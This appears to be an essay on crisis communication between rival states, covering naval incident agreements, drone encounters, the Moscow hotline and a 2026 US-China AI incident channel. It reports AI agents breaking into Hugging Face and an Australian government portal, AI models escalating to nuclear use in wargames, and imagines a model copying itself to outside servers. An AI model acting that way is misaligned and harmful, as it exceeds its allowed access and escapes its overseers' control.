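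Detecting lies would not be enough to prevent escalation. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland in which Mistral Large 3 reached the highest escalation score while telling few detectable lies and justifying its steps in legal and institutional language. When Claude played against a copy of itself in Payne's tournament, both sides generally found each other's threats credible, and the crisis became nuclear by the fourth turn. That was a single game, but it suggests that a state may respond to a threat it believes by striking harder.

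Rivals could still agree on a message that means "this was an accident" and on the actions that must accompany it. Pulling back the forces involved, or letting the other side watch them return to base, would be more convincing than the message alone, because a state that had escalated on purpose would have to give up its gains to do the same.

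## Uncrewed ships and aircraft meeting rival forces

During the Cold War, the American and Soviet navies agreed on signals to explain actions that could look like the start of a fight. A ship that turned its missile launchers could hoist flags to show that its crew was only testing them. The agreement is a confidence-building measure, an arrangement between states, often not legally binding, to share information or regulate conduct so that neither side misreads the other's actions. It assumes that ships and aircraft have people aboard, but armed forces now use many uncrewed ones.

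### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships bumped into each other, and both sides' ships and aircraft made threatening movements. The United States proposed talks in 1968. According to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, the naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they kept the discussion practical and out of politics. The two sides signed the agreement on 25 May 1972, and it took effect that day. It appears in the American treaty series as the State Department's *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*, so it is legally binding, though it sets no penalty for a breach.

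The agreement bans acts that a crew could mistake for an attack. According to the Federation of American Scientists, these include simulating attacks, launching objects towards the other side's ships and shining lights at their bridges. Aircraft must not perform aerobatics over ships, and a ship that shadows another must stay far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" it. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of activities that could endanger ships or aircraft.

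The two navies also added their own signals to the international code that all ships use. The edition of the code from the U.S. Coast Guard (2020) lists 52 of them, including these:

| Code | Meaning | What the other crew might otherwise think |
|---|---|---|
| SL 2 | Request your course, speed and passing intention | — |
| RT 2 | I intend to pass you on your port side | The ship is on a collision course |
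| PJ 3 | Caution, I have a steering casualty (a fault) | The ship is swerving at us on purpose |
| RU 8 | A submarine will surface within two miles of me within 30 minutes | A submarine is stalking us |
| UY 11 | I am testing my missile systems | The ship is about to fire |
| ZL 2 | Do you understand? Request acknowledgment | — |

Flag signalling includes a check on understanding. According to the US Navy manual *International Signaling*, the receiving ship raises an answering pennant halfway when it sees a signal and all the way only when it understands it. A readback does not make this distinction. However, losing the digit from "ZL 1" would reverse its meaning, from "received and understood" in the American-Russian list to "received but not understood" in the general code.

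Naval attachés exchange information about incidents, and the two navies review them at a yearly meeting. Worsening relations put the 1980 meeting in doubt. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) recounts that a legal adviser argued for going because the review was the place to seek redress for violations. The American delegation went to Moscow but declined the more lavish social events. The navies were still meeting in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* notes that twelve NATO members signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union.

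There is good evidence that the agreement helped. In 1985 the US navy secretary, John Lehman, said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The historian David Winkler found that they also became much less severe, according to a book review from Air University. The friendlier relations of the 1970s may explain part of the early fall, but not why incidents were still rare in the early 1980s, when relations were tense.

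The agreement covered only the high seas. In February 1988, two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage, and Soviet ships deliberately bumped them. Each side knew what the other was claiming, but they disagreed about the law until a joint statement on the rules of passage settled the question the following year.

### The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea

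In April 2014, 21 countries around the Pacific, including China, the United States, Japan and Russia, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (CUES). It gives naval ships a common radio procedure and a list of short coded signals. It also lists acts that a prudent commander should generally avoid, such as aiming guns or fire-control radar at another ship, or using a laser that could harm people or equipment. CUES is voluntary. China had opposed earlier drafts that might have given it legal standing.

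American and Chinese ships practised CUES together within months, and the two countries cited it in a memorandum on air and sea encounters later that year. Yet in 2018 a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of an American one in the South China Sea. There is no evidence for CUES comparable to Winkler's history of the 1972 agreement. CUES's lack of legal force is probably not the main reason the 2018 encounter happened. The Soviet Union was bound by the 1972 agreement at the time of the Crimea incident, and the captains in both cases were enforcing territorial claims, which a code of signals cannot resolve.

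### The collision over the Black Sea

On 14 March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted surveillance drone, in international airspace over the Black Sea. The American military said that the fighters repeatedly flew in front of the drone and dumped fuel on it, and that one then struck its propeller, forcing the operators to bring it down in the sea. Russia denied any contact and said that the drone had lost control after a sharp manoeuvre. American video shows a fighter spraying fuel as it approaches. The picture then cuts out, and when it returns, a propeller blade is bent.

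Russia said the drone had flown towards the Russian border with its transponder off, into an area that Russia had closed for its war in Ukraine, and that the fighters had gone up to identify it. Russia regarded the closure as a signal to stay away, which the United States had ignored. The United States did not accept that Russia could close international airspace. It described the flight as routine and said it would keep flying wherever international law allowed, so the flight was also a signal that the closure had no authority. The fuel was a vaguer signal. General Mark Milley, the top American officer, said the harassment was intentional but that he did not know whether the collision was.

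Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the fighters' conduct would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement requires pilots to use the greatest caution when they approach the other side's aircraft. But it was written when warships and warplanes had crews, so it defines aircraft as "manned" military craft and requires a ship to have a crew under naval discipline.

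The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, concludes in *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) that rules covering drones probably would not have prevented the collision, because nothing stops a state that wants to break them. Such rules would mainly have helped afterwards, by letting the United States raise a specific violation at the yearly review. The defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. American drones reportedly flew farther south in the following weeks, so the harassment may have achieved its purpose.

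### The underwater drone that China seized

On 15 December 2016, the American survey ship *Bowditch* was about to recover two underwater gliders roughly 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. A Chinese navy ship that had been following the *Bowditch* lowered a boat and took one of the gliders. The American crew demanded it back by radio. The Chinese crew acknowledged the call but sailed away with the glider.

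The Pentagon said the glider was clearly marked as American property and called it a "sovereign immune vessel", a legal status that protects a state's ships from seizure. China said its sailors had found an unidentified device and picked it up to protect passing ships. It returned the glider five days later. China's explanation is hard to believe because the mother ship was nearby and calling on the radio. But no agreed marking or radio signal identified a glider as a naval craft, so China could offer that explanation.

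The Black Sea dispute was about where the drone could fly, since nobody doubted what it was or whose it was, whereas in the South China Sea the object's legal status was in dispute. Under the 2014 American-Chinese memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent, but Shugart notes that its definitions appear to exclude uncrewed warships. The memorandum also directs commanders not to shine lasers at people, but it does not mention blinding a drone's cameras or jamming its control link, either of which could disable a craft without touching it.

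### Two proposals for new rules

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement". States would agree on how autonomous craft behave when they meet, tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, and set up a hotline for incidents. Horowitz and Scharre compare this to maritime prize law, which for centuries governed warships and privateers that their governments could not reach. A captain could interpret a vague instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", whereas an autonomous craft will follow its programming even when the result is not what its commander wants.

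Shugart's 2024 CNAS study covers all uncrewed craft, whether a person or software controls them. It recommends that the United States and its allies first declare that they will apply the existing rules to their own uncrewed craft, then seek small amendments to the American-Chinese agreements, and later negotiate a fuller set of rules. The fuller rules would include radio frequencies for talking to uncrewed craft, bans on blinding their navigation sensors and on putting nuclear weapons aboard, and a way to announce that a craft is out of control.

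CNAS argues that rivals who distrust each other should regulate only what they can check. The table lists what a crew would want to know about an approaching craft and whether each item can be checked.

| Question | Proposed answer | Could a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Is anyone aboard? | Paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast | Often, by looking |
| Is a person or software in control? | A marking for the level of autonomy | No |
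| Can it answer a call? | Agreed frequencies | Yes, by calling it |
| How will it manoeuvre? | The existing collision rules, adapted | Yes, by watching it |
| Will it shoot? | A declared rule, such as never firing first | Only when someone fires at it |
| Who is responsible for it? | Military consultations and a hotline | Sometimes |

### Showing that a craft has no crew

Rival forces could fairly easily agree on a light or flag that means "no crew aboard", but a signal for autonomy, like the turquoise lamps on driverless cars, would be much less reliable at sea. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* points out that remotely piloted and autonomous craft differ mainly in their software, which a rival cannot inspect from a distance. Many craft are also likely to switch to autonomous control if an enemy jams their radio link. A marking painted on the hull would then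 be wrong when the other side most needed to know who was in control.

A marking that shows whether a craft is acting on its own could mislead even when it is honest, because operators have sometimes misunderstood the automation in their own systems. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand can be more dangerous than no signal. It would be safer to mark the craft only as uncrewed and let others assume that it may be acting on its own.

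The international collision regulations assign lights, shapes and sounds to many kinds of vessel, but do not yet include any that identify a ship as uncrewed. In 2025 the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, postponed its voluntary code for autonomous ships from 2025 to May 2026 and its binding code from 2028 to 2032.

### Answering a hail

A warship that meets an unknown vessel usually calls it by radio. An uncrewed craft may not carry a radio for the usual frequencies, and the warship's crew may take its silence for defiance. The Russian navy uses two series of three explosions to warn a submerged submarine that it must surface within ten minutes or Russia will use force. An uncrewed submarine whose software did not recognise the pattern would stay submerged and risk attack.

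The craft could forward calls to a remote operator, as Waymo's cars send questions to remote staff, but only while its link works. Two vessels three nautical miles apart and closing at 30 knots meet in six minutes, which is enough time for an operator on duty to answer but not for a question sent through an embassy. If the link is down, the old naval code suits a machine well because software could answer "SL 2" with the craft's course, speed and intended passing side without understanding ordinary speech. The other crew could then check the answer against its radar.

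Uncrewed craft need a separate signal for loss of control. At sea, two red lights one above the other mean that a vessel cannot manoeuvre as the rules require, but a drone that has lost its link may still steer well. American air traffic control has a transponder code, 7400, for an uncrewed aircraft that has lost its control link. The code works because everyone in civilian airspace wants to avoid a collision. A rival might suspect that the signal was an excuse for sending a drone where it should not be, just as the models in Payne's games might not have accepted an admission of an accident. Letting the rival tow or disable the craft would be more credible, because the owner would risk losing it.

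### What rivals could expect, and who answers for it

Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could announce how its craft will behave even without an agreement. For example, it could declare that its craft will never fire first but will return fire. If every state did this, none would have a reason to start shooting.

This depends on each craft correctly recognising an attack. If a craft mistook a flare or a collision for gunfire in one encounter out of a thousand, the chance of at least one unprovoked shot in 500 encounters would be about 39%, by the same calculation as for an automatic nuclear launch system. The other side's craft would then correctly detect the shot and fire back, and both would have followed the rule. Requiring a person to approve each shot could stop this exchange, but only if the craft could still contact that person.

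It may also be unclear whom to call after an encounter. Several countries may own the same model of drone, and a company may operate one for a navy, as Saildrone has done for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf. A painted flag helps only if the state it represents accepts responsibility for the craft. A registration number and a telephone line to the command in charge would be more useful, because the other side could ask about a particular craft while it was still in view.

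### The exercise set in 2030

CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, tested the 2024 proposals with a group of officials, officers and AI specialists. In the scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire exercises around the disputed Spratly Islands, and the United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both had large numbers of uncrewed craft in the area. The participants split into groups, each assuming that the two countries had agreed a different set of measures before the crisis, and worked out how events might unfold. Founders Pledge, which helped to pay for the project, says the exercise exposed several weaknesses in the draft proposals.

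The main concern was that the measures might not hold in a full crisis. Either side might set them aside to use drones for risky moves that it would not attempt with a crew. Shugart calls such a move a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. The 2024 proposals let either side suspend most of the rules at any time, which makes the proposals easier to sign but means that a captain could not rely on the rules in a crisis, when a misreading would do the most harm.

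The participants nevertheless thought that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*. Shugart argues that careful driving reduces the risk of a crash even when other drivers are reckless. This argument is reasonable for collision avoidance but weaker for rules about weapons, where one side's restraint may give the other an advantage. A single exercise with invited experts is also better at finding flaws in a proposal than at predicting how the Chinese and American governments would behave.

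### Secrecy, exploitation and the value of an empty cockpit

Other navies can see whether a drone gives way or keeps its distance without knowing anything about its code. Rules about outward behaviour therefore largely avoid the objection that every navy will keep its craft's level of autonomy secret, because a rival could use the information to defeat them. A rival could still learn some secrets by provoking a drone and recording how it reacts, but it can do that today with or without an agreement.

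Exploitation is harder to prevent. A rival can herd a drone out of an area if it knows the drone will always give way, and can ram, net or jam it if it knows the drone will never fire first. The Russian pilots and the Chinese sailors did not need to fire. Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States would give away little, because it would probably program its craft to behave this way anyway. States could also publish how their craft avoid collisions but keep secret how they respond to interference. That would make accidents less likely, but a rival would still have to guess how much harassment would provoke a response from a drone or its owner.

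One objection to new rules is that the current gap may do some good. Losing a machine causes less anger than losing a crew, so states can test each other with drones and still back down. The United States answered both the 2016 seizure and the 2023 collision with protests. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. If new rules gave a drone the same status as a crewed ship, a government might feel more pressure to avenge it.

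In 2019, by Trump's own account, the United States came within minutes of striking Iran over a downed drone. States may take more risks when they expect the other side to tolerate the loss of a drone, and more minor clashes could create more chances for a serious one. Drones also share the sea and sky with crewed ships and aircraft. A fighter pilot who misjudges a pass at a drone can die in the collision, as a Chinese pilot did in 2001 after hitting an American spy plane with a crew of 24. An agreement could ban dangerous approaches to drones without treating the loss of one as an attack on a crew.

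## The US-China channel for AI incidents and the definitions behind it

Rules for drones would govern how navies behave when they meet, but after a collision the two governments would still need to find out quickly what had happened and whether it was deliberate. Incident channels are standing links that states set up to warn or question each other about such dangerous events. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to create one for AI. They can learn from more than sixty years of experience with such links, beginning with the one between Washington and Moscow.

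### The link between Moscow and Washington

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the American government took almost twelve hours to receive and decode a 3,000-word message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct link on 30 August 1963. It carried text between teleprinters, machines that typed out what an operator at the other end had entered, though people often picture it as a red telephone. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and each terminal had machines for both alphabets.

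A telephone call would have been faster, but a leader on the phone has to react at once to an interpreter's version of what the other leader said. With a written message, translators can compare their versions and advisers can discuss an odd phrase before anyone replies. Both sides also keep the same record. Each government writes in its own language because it is less likely to commit itself by accident in words it knows well, and the other side's translators can always check the original.

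The link proved useful on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, when Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty* off the Egyptian coast. The US Navy sent carrier aircraft to the scene, which Soviet commanders could have taken as a sign that the United States was entering the war. President Johnson used the link to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were only going to investigate.

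Operators test the link every hour. The first American test message was the typist's sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog, which uses every letter of the alphabet. Every letter arrived correctly, but the Soviet staff did not know the sentence's purpose and reportedly asked what it meant.

### Fixed forms at the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The centers exchange routine notices rather than messages between leaders. Under a 1988 agreement, each side must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching a strategic ballistic missile, including the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area.

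The centres use fixed formats for such notices. Translators need to translate the headings only once, an empty field stands out, and an officer can check the entries against what the radars detect. Regular traffic also familiarises both staffs with the equipment and the procedure before a crisis begins. But a notice can still fail to reach the radar crews, as Norway's probably did in 1995.

The closest precedent for an AI channel dates from 2013, when the United States and Russia extended the system to cyber incidents. Technical teams would exchange details of malicious software, the centres would carry formal questions about attacks that seemed to come from the other country, and senior officials could phone each other on a direct line in a crisis. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the centres to warn Russia against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but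 a form cannot settle a dispute when one government alleges a deliberate act and the other denies it.

### Calls that China did not answer

The American and Soviet systems worked because someone always answered, which the United States could not count on with China. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The American ambassador could not reach them either in the first hours after the mid-air collision off Hainan in 2001. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the White House, said in 2021 that the line to China had sometimes rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call just after a fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence ministry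 refused.

There are at least two explanations. Chinese officials may be unable to say anything until the leadership has decided on a position, which takes longer than a phone call allows. Chinese analysts have also objected to crisis lines in principle, comparing them to a seat belt that encourages the driver to speed. In their view, the United States would fly more surveillance missions near China if it could always call after an accident.

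The two explanations call for different remedies. If the problem is authority, a written form with a few factual fields would help, since a duty officer could confirm receipt without stating a position. If silence is a signal of displeasure, no format will produce an answer. AI incidents may suit a channel better than surveillance flights do, because either country could need to explain itself. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that an AI alert system does not require strategic trust, only an acknowledgement that both countries are vulnerable.

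### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes how their aims differed. China's delegation came mainly from the foreign ministry's department for North America, and China seemed to treat the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship and also used them to object to American controls on AI chips. Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear weapons later that year, but the talks lapsed when the American administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the channel was staffed.

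President Trump and President Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026. A foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that they had agreed their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). His statement did not mention an alert system.

The United States made that proposal on 20 September, when the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how this would work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that chip controls were not part of the proposal and that China had not yet said whether it accepted. The talks also covered tariff cuts, and China's commerce ministry called the meeting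 the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

China accepted within the week. The White House announced the channel late on 25 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington, and the Chinese State Council confirmed it the next day. The governments also said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

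Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech on 10 November, which The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions.

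The public account of that military understanding comes from the American side. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how it would work. Neither government appears to have announced the results of the dialogue round due in November. The two presidents are expected to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

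### What would count as an incident

The purpose of the channel has varied with the speaker and the occasion.

| Date | Source of the wording | What the channel is for |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | Bessent, after the New York talks | AI incidents that could threaten national security |
| 25 September | White House | "SI incidents" |
| 26 September | Chinese State Council | "AI incidents" |
| 10 November | Bessent's speech | Serious incidents |
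| 17 November | Press report of Bessent's position | Serious incidents involving a country's own models |

Some incidents would call for an alert under one of these definitions but not another. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents working together broke into Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models. The agents and the platform belonged to American companies, so American officials could have considered the break-in a domestic matter that did not threaten national security. But Chinese developers publish their models on Hugging Face too, so China could reasonably have expected a notice under the State Council's wording.

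In June, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). If a Chinese agent entered an American portal in the same way, the United States might notice before China did. It would then need to use the channel to ask China whether the agent was Chinese, and a rule that covers only warnings about a country's own models would not cover that question.

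Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notice each side would have to give the other. Little had changed by mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The governments may have settled some of this in private, but their AI companies would also need to know, because a company will usually discover its model is misbehaving before officials do.

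Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan was missing private companies. A company has reasons to delay an alert, which could expose its trade secrets and frighten its customers. Unless American law requires companies to report incidents to the US government within a few hours, the government may be unable to honor an agreement to alert China promptly.

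The word "serious" is no clearer than "serious possibility" was in 1951. China's rules on reporting cyber incidents have four levels of severity, and an American government scale runs from 0 to 5. The two countries would need to match one scale to the other or create a separate scale for AI. They would also have to decide whether to report near misses. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reserves "AI incident" for events that have led to harm and calls events that could plausibly lead to harm "hazards". If an engineer stopped a model while it was copying itself, the event would be a hazard under this definition, even though a rival would want to hear about it.

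### "SI", "AI" and "strategic stability"

According to the White House, the two governments agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", or SI, which is Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout the corresponding passage, as does Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which reports a channel for "AI-related incidents". The texts also differ slightly on timing. The next exchange is due "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one, so an October meeting would have satisfied only the American text.

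Four days after the state visit, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The law firm Arnold & Porter notes that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. In official American usage, the new term, SI, therefore covers the same systems that AI did, from chatbots to image classifiers.

Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. The Straits Times report on Bessent's speech explained SI as "superintelligence", and a Chinese official who read it that way could conclude that the American commitment covers only very powerful future systems. An American official deciding whether to report an ordinary trading program that had crashed a market might find the same reading convenient, and the text as written allows it.

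A larger disagreement concerns the arrangement's purpose. Both governments placed it within a "constructive" relationship of "strategic stability". In arms control, that term has a fairly narrow meaning. The United States and the Soviet Union linked it in 1990 to removing incentives for a nuclear first strike. A channel that prevents a software accident from looking like an attack fits that purpose well.

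China introduced the phrase in May with a wider meaning. Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* says that it relates as much to politics and economics as to the military balance, and that the White House repeated it in its own summary on 17 May. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets Xi's emphasis on the phrase and his warnings about Taiwan as an attempt to prolong the trade truce and gain time. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account of the talks, China asked the United States to exercise "extra caution" over Taiwan.

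The difference matters because China connects the AI talks to this wider idea. Xinhua's Japanese-language report *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) says a foreign ministry spokesman described dialogue with the United States on AI as part of building strategic stability based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. On that view, new American chip controls could damage strategic stability and give China a reason to suspend the channel. On the narrower view, a trade dispute would be the worst time to stop answering alerts. There is a precedent for suspension. In August 2022 China cancelled several military talks with the United States after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The United States tightened its chip controls again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the meeting went ahead, which is mildly encouraging.

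### What "human involvement" could mean

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways in one interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human.

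When a missile is seconds away, a warship's automatic gun can detect it, track it and fire without waiting for approval. The first version would forbid this unless switching the gun on counts as involvement. The second would probably allow it, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major action. The third would let software select every target in a campaign as long as a general had approved the campaign.

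Official definitions of autonomous weapons already differ in a similar way. The Pentagon's directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A 2018 Chinese paper for talks at the United Nations lists five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, including the absence of human intervention during the entire task and "impossibility for termination", meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. A drone that chooses its own targets but obeys a recall order is autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one. If both governments promised to keep humans in control of autonomous weapons, China could consider its promise kept without applying it to that drone.

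### Parallel glossaries

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have worked on such differences in an unofficial dialogue on AI and security that began in 2019. Their experts compile parallel glossaries, which list the American and Chinese definitions of a term side by side without requiring the two sides to merge them. In 2025 they exchanged definitions of terms for AI risks.

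Separate definitions suit two rivals better than a joint dictionary would. Negotiators who must agree on one definition tend to choose words vague enough for each side to interpret freely, as Kent's board did in 1951. Two definitions show where the sides differ, so an official drafting an alert can see which word to avoid. But the glossaries come from scholars and bind neither government, and a duty officer would have to know they exist and have them at hand.

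The word "safety" shows why translation alone is not enough. English speakers distinguish AI safety, which is mostly about accidents, from AI security, which is mostly about attackers. Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both. An American alert about a "safety incident" could reach a Chinese official as an *anquan* incident, which could also mean a break-in by a foreign intelligence service. This ambiguity is especially harmful in a warning meant mainly to show that nobody intended an attack. The sender should write "accident" or "attack", or state that it does not know which occurred.

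"Loss of control" also needs a careful definition. It can mean that a model is ignoring its operator's instructions, that it is acting on outside computers while still running on the company's machines, or that it has copied itself somewhere else. The company can end the second kind of incident by switching off its machines, but in the third, the copies would keep running.

Brookings recommends that official talks start with a short list of narrowly defined risks that both countries can treat as technical problems, and postpone red lines and limits on releases until the two sides trust each other more. Shared definitions for a few kinds of incident would be a good first item because the two governments could finish them without revealing how their best models work.

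### An alert about an escaped model

Suppose an American company discovers that one of its models has copied its own files to 40 outside servers, 12 of them in China. The copies are searching for more computers to run on. Nobody knows why, and Chinese network defenders have just noticed unusual traffic from American addresses. The American government wants to tell China what has happened before China concludes that it is under attack. A useful alert would need at least these fields:

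| Field | Entry | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Type | First alert; not a test | Taking a drill for a real event, or the reverse |
| Number and time | US-1, 14:20 UTC | Acting on an old report after a newer one |
| Authority | American government, duty officer | Taking a company's guess for an official position |
| System | Model name and digital fingerprints of its files | Searching for the wrong software |
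| Event | Copied itself to 40 outside servers; 12 in China, addresses attached | Assuming that the company can switch it off |
| Cause | Unknown; no American agency or company ordered it | Taking an accident for an attack |
| Further copies | Likely (55–80%) | Reading different odds into "likely" |
| Action under way | Company has shut down its own copy; no American action on Chinese networks | Taking the response for a second attack |
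| Request | Isolate the 12 servers and keep their records | Waiting because nobody asked for anything |
| Next report | 15:20 UTC, even if nothing has changed | Taking silence for an all-clear |

As with probabilities, each field needs an "unknown" option, because a guess entered under "cause" and corrected an hour later would look like a change of story. Each government could write its entries in its own language, as on the Moscow link, while the headings, units and event types would have fixed translations.

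China's reply should include both a readback and a back brief. The readback would establish that all 12 addresses arrived correctly. In the back brief, the Chinese officer might explain that technicians can isolate nine servers immediately, but that the other three run a hospital's records and need two hours. The American side would then know why three copies were still active and would not mistake the delay for a refusal.

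Silence would be costly here. If the copies doubled every *T* hours, each one would have become

2^(*t*/*T*)

copies after *t* hours. With a doubling time of two hours, a single copy would become 64 in half a day. The doubling time is an assumption, and defenders would probably slow the spread, but an alert that waits for a political decision could arrive too late to be of any use.

China would still have to decide whether to believe the alert. A state that had launched a cyberattack could blame a runaway model, just as a state in Payne's games could have passed off a deliberate escalation as an accident. The statement that nobody ordered the event is therefore weak evidence. The list of addresses and file fingerprints is much better evidence because China could use it to find and block the copies, so an attacker who handed over a complete list would be giving up the attack. China could not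 be sure that the list was complete, but it could check whether the activity stopped on the servers it isolated.

The same list creates a temptation, because China would learn from it exactly where to find 12 copies of a valuable advanced model. China could isolate the servers, report that it had done so and keep the files to study. The United States would have no reliable way to check, and fear of this outcome could make American officials delay the alert or leave out the addresses, which make it believable. The two governments could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance not to study or use each other's escaped models, although each would have to rely on the other's word. Companies could help by encrypting their stored models, so that copied files are useless without a key, but this does not protect a copy that is already running.

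### When vague wording helps

Diplomats often leave words vague on purpose, and some of the most successful examples come from American relations with China. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China. When the two countries established relations in 1979, the Chinese text used *chengren*, a word closer to "recognises". The American government kept to its English text. The two countries have traded and negotiated for almost half a century without resolving the difference.

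Vague wording also ended the crisis after the 2001 collision. China demanded an apology before it would release the American crew, who had landed on Hainan island, and the United States did not accept that it was at fault. With precise wording, one government would have had to back down in public. The American ambassador instead signed a letter saying that his country was "very sorry" for the Chinese pilot's death and for landing without permission. Chinese state media translated this with a phrase that readers could take as a deep apology, while American officials said the letter was not an apology. The crew left the next day.

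The same technique can cause disputes later. In November 1967 the UN Security Council called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The English text has no "the" before "territories", whereas the French text can mean all of them. The ambiguity helped the resolution pass unanimously, but governments have argued ever since about how much land it covers.

Whether vagueness does harm depends largely on what people have to do with the text. The 2001 letter had served its purpose once the crew was free. The one-China formula mostly required each government not to press the point. The 1967 resolution called for an action that nobody could carry out without deciding what the words meant. An alert channel is more like the resolution, and an officer may also have only minutes to interpret a message.

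The two governments therefore do not need to agree about "SI" and "AI", or even about the purpose of strategic stability, if both terms lead to the same working instructions. They could leave the public agreement unchanged and add a technical annex that lists the events that require an alert, the fields in the message, the offices that receive it and the time allowed for a reply. The American and Soviet navies kept their 1972 talks on incidents at sea similarly practical. Godek and Elmgren find in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* that US-China dialogues on shared risks can last when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

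A precise list also has drawbacks. A government could stay silent about an incident just below the threshold without breaking the agreement, and the list would omit events that nobody foresaw. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers allow for this by letting either side send other notices as a gesture of goodwill. An AI channel could combine a short list of compulsory alerts with voluntary notices, which would give the staff practice. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Given the history of unanswered calls, an hourly test message that a Chinese officer has to acknowledge may be more useful at first than a perfect definition of an incident.

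## International bodies that could set and enforce a standard

A message format agreed between the United States and China would bind only those two governments. But a runaway AI model could copy itself to servers in Brazil as easily as to servers in China, and a crewless freighter may meet ships from a dozen countries on one voyage. International bodies already write rules for encounters between aircraft and ships from different countries, and for radio communication. Some rules are binding and others are voluntary, and few apply to armed forces.

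### How a text becomes a rule

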